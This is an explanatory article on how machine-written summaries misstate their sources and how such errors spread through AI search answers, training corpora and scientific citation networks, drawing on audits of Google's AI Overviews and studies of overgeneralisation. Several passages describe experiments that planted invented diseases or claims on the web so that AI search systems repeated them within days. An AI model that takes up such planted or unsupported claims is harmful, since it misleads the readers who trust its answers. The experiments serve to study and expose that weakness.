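# How errors in machine-written summaries spread into model training and public understanding

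## What a summary error is and the routes by which it travels

A machine summary is a text in which a language model restates one or more sources. The term covers a chatbot's digest of a research paper, a news app's three-line version of an article, and the AI answers that search engines show above their links. Google's AI Overviews are probably the most widely read of these. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of their medical answers, gives a figure of 2.5 billion monthly users. Some machine summaries misstate their sources. When people and machines reuse those summaries, the misstatements can turn up in places where nobody can tell that a summary was involved.

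In an invented example, researchers give a drug to 40 hospital patients and report that it eased their pain. A language model summarises the paper as "The drug eases pain." That sentence is plausible and may even be true, but it leaves out the 40 patients and the hospital, and it turns a past result into a general property of the drug. A reader at home with a sore back would infer that the drug could help them, which the researchers never tested.

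### How a language model writes a summary

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Developers build it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well across a training corpus, the body of text it learns from. To write a summary, the program starts from the source text and the user's request, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. The pick is partly random (Druck and Smith, 2026, *RAG Collapse*), so the same request can produce "eased pain in 40 hospital patients" one time and "eases pain" the next. The basic procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the source text.

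When a user asks a chatbot whether the drug eases pain and supplies no paper, the answer can come from the model's weights alone. The model then answers with words that its training made likely, and it cannot trace the answer to any particular document in the training corpus. With retrieval, the system searches for relevant pages when the user asks the question and places their text beside it. The model writes its answer from that text and can cite the pages.

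In its guidance for website owners, Google says that its AI answers draw on pages that its ranking systems pull from the search index, and that links to supporting pages appear with the answer. The model also writes extra queries, so a question about a lawn full of weeds triggers further searches about herbicides and about removing weeds without chemicals. The answer can therefore draw on a wider set of pages. Readers can check the answer against the linked pages, but retrieval does not guarantee that the two match. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of claims.

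A model that retrieves a source can still draw on what it learned in training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave nine models short lists of facts to turn into sentences. Some of the facts were true, and in others the researchers had swapped names and dates. The swaps changed how faithfully the models wrote by only about 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet one model, given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, wrote 1620, the true year. Turning a list into a sentence is simpler than summarising an article, so the result is only a hint about summaries, but it shows that an apparent restatement can contain material from outside the source.

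### What counts as an error

A summary error is a difference in meaning between a summary and its source that would mislead a reader about the source's content. The test is whether the summary matches its source, not whether it is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes text that is false from text that departs from the material supplied to the model. In its example of a departure, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine, and the summary says the regulator rejected it. The pain drug is a less obvious case. If a trial with 10,000 people later shows that the drug works for nearly everyone, the summary will still have misstated the study of 40. An accurate summary of a bad study contains no summary error, even if it does harm.

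Every summary leaves things out, and an omission matters when it misleads readers. A summary can leave out the hospital's name without misleading anyone, but many readers may be misled if it doesn't mention that the patients were in hospital. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied a loss of this kind called overgeneralisation, which means restating a finding more broadly than the source does. They looked for shifts from a counted group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from description to advice. If a paper reports that a drug eased pain in the patients studied, writing "the drug eases pain" drops the group and changes the tense, and writing "doctors should prescribe the drug" adds advice. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are often legitimate where the evidence supports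 them, and they did not judge whether the original papers' own conclusions went too far. They argue that summaries should be faithful to the source because a person who asks for a summary of a paper has not asked for a bolder conclusion.

Other errors add material that is not in the source. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unsupported text, separates overgeneralisation from invented detail, which in the drug example might be a dose that appears nowhere in the paper. An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited source does not back, even if it is true. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. A checker can look up an invented dose or a fabricated reference and fail to find it. Overgeneralisation is harder to spot at a glance, because every word of "the drug eases pain" has a counterpart in the study.

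### Four routes out of the summary

Suppose a health blogger reads the summary, writes in a post that "the drug eases pain", and links to the study. The post now repeats the error, and the link suggests that the blogger read the paper. Scholars were citing papers they hadn't read long before language models existed. *GhostCite* (2026) reports an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of their citations from secondary sources without consulting the original work.

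As an experiment, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024, she and colleagues posted two blog entries and two preprints about it. The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up. Other scientists still cited the preprints, which indicates that they had not read them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

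The blogger's post can also reach search results and AI answers. Google must index a page before showing it in an AI answer, and the page then competes with every other page on the subject. Machine-written text can also reach these results and answers without a blogger repeating it. In January 2026, MITSMR Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reported tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT drew on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model.

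Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, may also collect the same post for a training corpus. Developers filter what the crawlers collect, but the filters are unlikely to remove a fluent sentence about a drug. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It does not estimate how many of those pages contain errors. Corrections can also enter search corpora and training pipelines, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which lists them along with papers, reviews and citations.

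Finally, a summary error can affect what a reader believes. The person with the sore back reads "the drug eases pain" at the top of a results page and may look no further. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. They also cite an experiment with mock search pages in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies. When readers click less, they have fewer chances to notice the 40 hospital patients. But a drop in clicks doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false, which researchers have to measure separately.

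### The fast loop and the slow loop

These routes feed back into one another. If a writer takes "the drug eases pain" from an AI answer and publishes it, a search engine indexes the new page, and the next AI answer may quote it. This fast loop needs no change to the model. Google tells website owners that crawling a new or altered page takes from a few days to a few weeks, but it can be quicker. A BBC technology journalist, interviewed for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, published a false ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters on a personal website with little traffic, and Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours.

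Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, timed the first half of the loop more carefully. They published articles about a concept they had invented, and 8 of 10 AI search platforms cited the articles within seven days. Conditions were favourable because the articles sat on sites that the platforms already cited often, and no competing pages existed. On an already widely discussed topic of opinion, only 3 of the 10 platforms cited the new material. A single careless post about a well-studied painkiller should therefore have less effect than one about an obscure compound. When Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, citations fell, but some platforms kept citing the missing pages during the test's remaining four days.

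Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, simulated what happens when a model's answers become its sources. They had a model answer a question from web pages, turned its answer into an article, added the article to the pages for the next round, and repeated this many times. In about 80% of 1,528 runs, the answers ended up essentially the same every time. The simulations left out the new human writing that would keep appearing, and in two of the three designs the model always received its own articles. They also used questions without a single correct answer, so the result concerns lost variety, not whether a specific mistake survives.

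The slow loop passes through training. A crawler collects the blogger's post, a developer trains a new model on the crawl, and that model may write "the drug eases pain" without being given a document to summarize. People publish what it writes, and a later crawl collects the new pages. Each cycle takes as long as building and releasing a model. The error is also harder to undo in this loop, because deleting the post doesn't change a model already trained on it.

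The best-known trace of this loop is a nonsense phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s in which scanning software had joined words from neighbouring columns. When they fed snippets of the original papers to several models, GPT-3 completed them with the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They named Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages, as the most likely source. The case is good evidence that a model can pick up an error from its corpus, but weaker evidence about overgeneralisation, because a phrase like "eases pain" also occurs in many true sentences and is not strange enough to spot.

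Observers can easily confuse the training and retrieval loops. Osmanovic Thunström, in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, explains the spread of the invented disease bixonimania mainly through Common Crawl and training. But Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were already repeating claims about the condition in April 2024, at most a few months after the first posts, and that speed fits retrieval better. Osmanovic Thunström also describes a full loop, in which a peer-reviewed paper cited the disease and the chatbots then treated it as better established.

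### Why citations are a useful model

Bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications and citations, can help trace how these errors spread because scientific papers leave unusually good records. A citation has a date and names its source, and a checker can usually obtain the original. If one paper from 2024 and another from 2025 both cite the invented study for the claim that the drug eases pain, a researcher can put them in order, compare each sentence with the study, and look for signs that the later author copied the earlier one. Some checks have a yes or no answer. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses scientific references for its audit of machine errors because it is unambiguous whether a cited work exists.

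The comparison with citation errors is weak in several places. A search engine may compose an AI answer for one query and never show it again, so there may be no dated copy to examine. An answer generated from a model's weights has no source to name. Authors also make citation errors one at a time, mostly through carelessness, whereas a single model writes for millions of people and can independently produce the same overgeneralisation in thousands of summaries, which makes identical wording poor evidence of copying. Even the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen twice. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably got it from a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot.

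Anyone studying how errors spread therefore needs to distinguish making a new error from copying an existing one. Three probabilities matter most. The new-error rate, M, is the probability that a writer or system introduces a new error when restating a claim. The source-reading rate, R, is the probability that whoever restates a claim takes it from the original rather than from another restatement. The repair rate, c, is the probability that someone copying a faulty restatement notices and corrects the error.

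A blogger who works from the summary repeats "the drug eases pain" unless something about the sentence prompts a check. A blogger who reads the study of 40 patients can still get it wrong, but that mistake starts a new lineage, meaning an error and all the copies that descend from it. Similarly, when a search engine fetches the blogger's post and not the study, its AI answer is based on the restatement, no matter how faithfully the model follows the post.

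## Measuring how often machine summaries misstate their sources

Researchers estimate the new-error rate by comparing summaries with their sources and counting the errors. Reported rates range from zero to above 70%. The systems differ in quality, but the researchers also counted different things, so figures that look comparable often are not.

### From a summary to an error rate

A researcher first chooses the texts to be summarized. Medical abstracts, trending searches and quiz questions about obscure dates differ in how hard they are to restate, so this choice affects the measured error rate. The researcher then splits each summary into single claims, because the source may support only part of a sentence. For example, "The drug eased pain and had no side effects" contains two claims. A person or a second language model compares each claim with the source and labels any mismatch.

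Finally, the researcher divides the number of faults by a total, such as the number of claims or the number of summaries. If ten summaries contain ten claims each, and every summary has one faulty claim, then 10% of claims and 100% of summaries are faulty. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the denominator to interpret them.

Most errors fall into four types. Suppose the invented study of 40 hospital patients also reported that six of them felt dizzy and that the relief faded after a week.

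| Fault | What the summary does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something that readers need | It mentions the relief but not that it faded |
| Overgeneralisation | Restates the finding more broadly | "The drug eases pain" |
| Contradiction | Conflicts with the source | "No patient had side effects" |
| Invention | Adds material that the source lacks | "Patients took 20 mg a day", when the paper gives no dose |

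A checker who goes through a summary claim by claim can find overgeneralisations, contradictions and inventions, but not omissions, because they leave no claim to check. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the source, or from a list of what a good summary should contain, and look for what is missing. Most large audits start from the summary, so they provide little information about omissions.

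### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues applied the claim-by-claim method to Google's AI Overviews. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 searches from its US lists of trending queries. Just over half were about sport. Google returned an overview for only 7,583 searches (13.7%), but for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions. The researchers excluded overviews that had no checkable claim or cited only social media, which left 7,491 overviews containing 98,020 claims.

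A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into one-fact claims that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. An overview about the 2026 American football draft, for instance, became 13 claims about dates, venues and broadcasters. The same model then compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels.

Xu and colleagues found clear support for 84.6% of claims and support in vaguer terms for another 4.4%. They counted the remaining 11.0% as unsupported. Cited pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. No cited page mentioned the other 7.0%, which Xu and colleagues label "omitted". This label covers inventions and other claims missing from the cited pages, not things that the summary left out. For example, one overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available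 on a site called AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. In one contradiction, an overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, while a cited page explained that it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Two annotators checked the model's work. In 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims broke the rules, for instance by leaving a pronoun unexplained, but the model had skipped 273 facts, about one in six. The annotators also relabelled 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98. In the other two, the model was too lenient. This is good evidence that the claims it flagged lacked support, but weaker evidence about the claims it passed, because the annotators checked only 20 of the 82,933 claims it called clearly supported.

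The 11.0% may be too high. Xu and colleagues did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, so a claim taken from a video could count as unsupported. If those sites backed every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Live information also caused claims to fail the check. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mainly because weather forecasts had changed before the crawler fetched the cited pages.

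The unsupported share may also be too low. Xu and colleagues count vague matches as support. In one example from the model's instructions, the claim is that a phone has an improved camera, and the page mentions only "several hardware upgrades". If such matches didn't count as support, the unsupported share would be 15.4%. Xu and colleagues also had no label for overgeneralisation, so a checker could well mark "the drug eases pain" as supported when the source is a study of 40 patients.

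The same data look worse when counted by overview rather than by claim. About 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, and in 64 overviews every claim was unsupported. The unsupported claims were probably clustered. At about 13 claims per overview, a random spread would have left only about 22% of overviews with no unsupported claims, but 41.9% had none.

The audit also covered how Google selects sources. Of the domains that overviews cited, 29.8% appeared nowhere on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. On a credibility score from 0 to 1, built from expert and crowd ratings of news sites, cited domains averaged 0.732 and first-page results averaged 0.611, though the top three results alone scored slightly higher than the cited domains. Source quality was largely independent of whether claims were supported, so choosing more reputable pages would not be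 enough to remove the errors.

Google's overviews also kept changing. When the same search trended on different days and produced an overview each time, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons. Two researchers who ask Google the same question may therefore be judging different texts.

### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

The New York Times asked a startup called Oumi to test whether the claims in Google's AI Overviews were true, which Xu and colleagues did not test. Oumi ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled. It ran them in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, according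 to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article.

Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions because they measure different things. For example, someone might ask whether the drug eased pain in hospital patients, and the AI might answer with five claims and cite a single page about the study.

| Claim in the answer | Is it true? | Does the cited page back it? |
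|---|---|---|
| The drug eased pain in 40 hospital patients | Yes | Yes |
| It comes as a tablet | Yes | No, the page does not mention this |
| A regulator approved it in 2019 | Yes | No, the page does not mention this |
| The patients' average age was 61 | No, it was 51, but the page has a misprint | Yes |
| The trial took place in York | No, it was in Leeds | No, the page gives Leeds |

Two of the five claims are wrong (40%), three are unsupported (60%), and only one is both. The answer to the question itself is right, so a test that scores only that answer, as Oumi's accuracy test did, records no error.

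Real answers show the same mixture. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google gave 1987, a year late. One of its three links led to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987, so the wrong answer had some support. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list, which includes Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

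Oumi reports that cited sources supported 67% of claims and that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. It used GPT-5 to judge correctness and its own model, built to detect unsupported text, to judge support. Oumi's staff checked both models' judgments by hand on a small sample. On 25 accurate overviews, the support model produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the main text of each page. A claim supported elsewhere on the page could therefore fail Oumi's test but pass theirs.

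Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Oumi replied to the first point that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about 3% on a cleaned version that Google itself produced. The second objection is stronger, because difficult trivia questions cannot measure how often ordinary searches go wrong. It also weakens the article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which applies the error rate to all of Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year. If only 13.7% of searches produced an overview, as in the sample of trending queries, the estimate would fall from about 50 million an hour to about 7 million. Even that figure depends on everyday questions being as hard as SimpleQA's.

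### A health audit with a much higher rate

In September 2026, a team at Northwestern University entered 3,611 health questions into Google for the paper *Does the Citation Matter?*. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The team estimates that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements, which leaves about 43% unsupported, nearly four times the rate Xu and colleagues found.

The estimate involves a correction. The automated judge, a public version of Oumi's detector, passed only 47.1% of statements. People judged 100 of the same statements, and the comparison showed how often the machine was right. It recognised 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported (its specificity). A standard formula uses these two figures to adjust the raw rate:

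corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

The correction rests on 100 statements, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%. Even its upper end implies far more unsupported statements than 11%.

Health as a topic cannot explain the gap. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, 94.8% of health claims were supported, the highest share of any of the 19 categories, though only 74 health searches produced overviews. The Northwestern team points to its harder questions and different judge. Support was lower for harder questions, but only slightly, with 46.3% of statements passing for the most complex questions and 52.2% for the simplest.

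The rules for counting probably matter more. The Northwestern team accepted support only from the pages attached to a particular statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted it from any page the overview cited. The teams also differed on advice. In one health answer, Google tells a parent whose child has bumped their head to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommends. Xu and colleagues instructed their model to skip advice and instructions, so they would not have counted a sentence like that.

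GPT-4.1 separately graded the overviews against doctors' lists of what a good answer to each question should include or avoid. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made one. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness was unrelated to how well its sources supported it.

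The lists are one way to measure what an answer leaves out. But they describe what a doctor would want to see rather than what the cited pages contain, so a missing point is not necessarily a summary error. A researcher could adapt the method by writing each list from the source.

### Overgeneralisation in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralisation, which search audits can miss. Between early 2024 and March 2025, they collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the results are not an estimate for current systems.

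Some models overgeneralized far more often than others. Given 100 medical abstracts and a plain request for a summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B drew a broad conclusion that was not in the abstract in 71 cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48, DeepSeek in 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14. The models rarely made the opposite mistake. ChatGPT-4o, for example, narrowed a broad conclusion in only three cases.

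In one abstract, either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In LLaMA's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option", with no mention of the doses or the time limit. Other cases were milder, such as a summary that counted as broader because it changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding that linked weight-loss surgery to less cancer. Peters and Chin-Yee classified conclusions by grammatical form, so their rates include changes of tense that might mislead few readers. The rate of errors in the sense used here is probably lower.

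Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The number of broad conclusions rose from 29 to 67 for DeepSeek and from 48 to 61 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 14 to 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this explanation. Setting the randomness of a model's word choice to its lowest level reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a typical setting.

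Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human writers. They took 100 medical papers that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise the same papers. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the papers. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries as in the experts', but the difference in frequency would be smaller. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for instance, about 76% of the machine summaries would have. The experts were also writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

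Evidence about more recent models is thin. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test in which four models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no invented or distorted statements in 75 answers each. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 2 and GPT-5 Nano produced 7. A model with no such errors in 75 independent answers could still have a true error rate as high as 4%. All four models also left out many points that the experts had included, and the larger models did so slightly more often. The test suggests that strong models can now answer specific questions about a paper with few distortions, but a set question gives a model less room to generalise than a free summary does.

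The older tendency to report findings as unquantified general statements may persist. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which is mainly about how people and models interpret broad claims, found that ChatGPT-5 preferred to report findings this way, while the human respondents clearly did not.

### Answers about the news

Journalists judged whole answers instead of single claims for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers from late May and early June 2025.

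They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and a problem of some size in 81%. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%.

When asked in French whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France programme as though it were reporting and changed the wording of the quotation. It linked to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of the information. A claim-by-claim audit would record several faults in this answer, but the broadcasters recorded it as one answer with significant problems.

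Answers to questions about fast-moving stories had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. A different set of questions could have produced a very different headline figure. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible, which most users would not do, and they have an interest in how assistants treat their work.

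The BBC had run an earlier round by itself. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But it was still using the 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe assistants as they were about a year and a half ago.

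### How often people misstate their sources

Researchers have also measured how often people make these errors. Cobb and colleagues (2024) compared 3,347 claims in psychology papers with the works cited to support them. They judged about 19% of the claims inaccurate. Roughly half of these errors lost nuance, and the rest mischaracterised the source outright. In medicine, the 2025 update of Jergas and Baethge's meta-analysis, which pools many separate studies, found errors in about 17% of quotations, around half of them serious. A "quotation" here is any statement with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

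The 11% unsupported rate for AI Overviews compares favorably with these figures, but they don't establish whether Google's system represents its sources more accurately than psychologists do. The denominators are similar, since both methods check a claim against what it cites. However, the scholars were making technical statements about research, while most of the trending searches concerned sport and entertainment. An author usually gives one or a few references for a claim, whereas an overview cited eight pages on average, and Xu and colleagues accepted support from any of them. Cobb and colleagues also counted lost nuance as an error, which the AI Overviews audit had no label for.

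Comparisons within one study are safer, because the texts, the rules and the judges stay the same. Oumi's two rounds are reasonable evidence that Google's answers became more accurate but less well supported. The BBC's two rounds suggest that news answers improved, although the second also switched to the free versions of the assistants. The comparison with NEJM Journal Watch is the most direct test of machines against people among the studies described here, but the models it tested are now out of date.

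None of the human citation studies measures the rate of new errors separately, because the checker marks a claim as wrong whether its author misread the paper or copied someone else's mistaken description. Peters and Chin-Yee come closer, at least for overgeneralisation, because they gave each model the original text. An audit of search answers can miss a copied error entirely, because a cited page that contains the same error fully supports the claim.

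## Tracing one error back to its origin

An audit that compares an answer with the pages it cites goes back only one step. If a cited page already contains the error, the checker has to trace the claim back through earlier sources until they find a restatement that disagrees with its own source, which is where the error began. In scientific papers, citations show most of this path. Elsewhere, investigators have had to rely on dates, odd wording and, in one case, a false claim that researchers planted themselves.

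### Building a claim network

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a single claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the medical literature. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this, and the idea was guiding research and treatment trials. Greenberg, a neurologist, wanted to know how these statements were connected to each other and to the experiments.

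Greenberg built a claim network, a map of all the documents that state one claim and the citations between them. Greenberg searched PubMed, a large index of medical papers, for English-language articles that might link muscle disease to beta amyloid or to the molecules it comes from, and found 766. Greenberg kept the 242 papers that had a sentence about the claim and copied out each such sentence with its references. Every reference became an arrow from the citing paper to the cited one. Of the 675 arrows, 636 supported the claim, 21 were critical and 18 were neutral. Greenberg also marked which papers contained relevant experiments and which only discussed other people's.

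An ordinary citation database can't replace this work, because it records that one paper cites another but not for which statement. Identifying the statement takes a lot of reading and judgment. A second researcher checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data, so most of the map depends on one person's reading. Greenberg accepts that people can reasonably interpret the same sentence differently.

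A citation path follows the arrows from paper to paper, and the number of paths can grow quickly. If ten papers cite a review for a claim and the review cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths from a paper to an experiment. In the amyloid network, the 636 supportive citations formed 220,553 paths, while the 21 critical ones formed only 28. The supportive total is so large because many paths run through the same few papers, so it doesn't measure the amount of evidence.

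### Citation bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg found three distortions in the network. One was citation bias, which means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with the claim. Greenberg compared ten papers that looked for the molecules in patients' muscle. Four papers, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or refuted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

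The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments, or about 50 each, compared with about two for each critical paper. Rivalry between laboratories can't fully explain the gap, because two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. The researchers who wrote one of these two papers never cited its data again, though they cited other experimental papers on amyloid 104 times. However, no review article mentioned the critical data, so many later authors may not have known it existed, and the gap doesn't prove that anyone hid evidence on purpose.

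Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it. One review article lay on 63% of the citation paths, and four reviews by a single research group lay on 95%, compared with 8% for four other papers picked at random. An error in one of those four reviews could therefore have reached most of the field. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, while papers rarely mentioned the experiments that contradicted the claim.

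Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, describe a similar case in pain research. Doctors coined the term pseudoaddiction in 1989 for patients who seem addicted to opioids but are seeking relief from undertreated pain. By 2014 the term had appeared in 224 articles. Only 18 contributed to the idea or questioned it, and none of those tested it empirically.

Greenberg's third distortion, invention, is the most similar to a summary error. It covers several ways authors create a fact by citing badly, including the four below.

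| Form of invention | What the citing author does | Example from the amyloid papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it found no amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two |
| Citation transmutation | Turns a cited hypothesis into a fact | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that precede other damage |
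| Dead end citation | Cites a paper that contains nothing on the point | 9 of 37 citations for the idea that amyloid builds up before other damage |
| Back door invention | Lists a brief abstract as though it were a full paper | 17 citations to 12 abstracts, spread over seven papers |

The transmutation example shows how a claim network can be used to find where an error began. If amyloid causes the damage, it must appear before the damage does. Greenberg found 27 papers that stated this order as a hypothesis, as likely or as a fact. A checker can sort such papers by date and look for the earliest one that states the order as fact but cites only papers that state it as a hypothesis. That paper introduced a new error. Later papers that state the order as fact and cite that paper probably repeat its error, while one that cites the original hypothesis may have made the same mistake independently.

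Over ten years, the three diverted citations in the table developed into 7,848 supportive paths. The errors also spread to grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, all of them funded. Eight contained citation bias or invention, and some applicants used an invented fact to justify the research they wanted to do. The agency had apparently released the most relevant proposals, so eight in nine is not an estimate for grant proposals in general.

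To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg also simulated a network in which every author who supported the claim cited comparable critical work available at the time. An algorithm then scored each paper's authority from the pattern of links, much as many search engines score web pages. In the real network, the ten most authoritative papers all supported the claim. In the simulated one, five of the six neglected papers also became authorities. The simulation shows that a ranking based on links can reflect authors' citing habits more than the balance of the experiments. It doesn't establish what the researchers would have believed, since adding links to a paper raises its score.

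A claim network shows how a belief spread, but not whether it is true. Greenberg, for example, did no experiments on whether amyloid injures muscle. The network also records which papers authors cited, but not which ones they read. Someone who takes a claim from a review and cites the original experiment looks the same in the network as someone who read the experiment, so citations alone can't establish the source-reading rate, R.

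### A five-sentence letter about hospital patients

In January 1980, the New England Journal of Medicine published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reprints it in full. Porter and Jick had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and considered only one major. They concluded that addiction was rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

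The letter gave no doses, treatment times or methods. It did not state how many of the 11,882 patients had a history of addiction, so readers could not calculate the addiction rate among those who had none. David Juurlink, a drug-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were very limited. Cases could have gone unrecorded or come to light only after patients went home.

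Leung, Macdonald, Juurlink and two colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, examined every citation of the letter they could find up to 30 March 2017 and counted 608 citing articles. Eleven other letters the journal published at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each article portrayed the letter. They found that 439 articles (72.2%) used the letter to support the claim that patients who take opioids seldom become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients were in hospital.

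Those two groups overlap by at least 322 articles, since 439 and 491 add up to 322 more than the total. More than half of all the citing articles, then, used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare without mentioning the hospital. This is the same kind of overgeneralisation as in the invented drug study, where "eased pain in 40 hospital patients" became "eases pain". The 80.8% figure alone is a less reliable measure of error, because an author who cites the letter to criticise it or to make an unrelated point may have no reason to mention the hospital.

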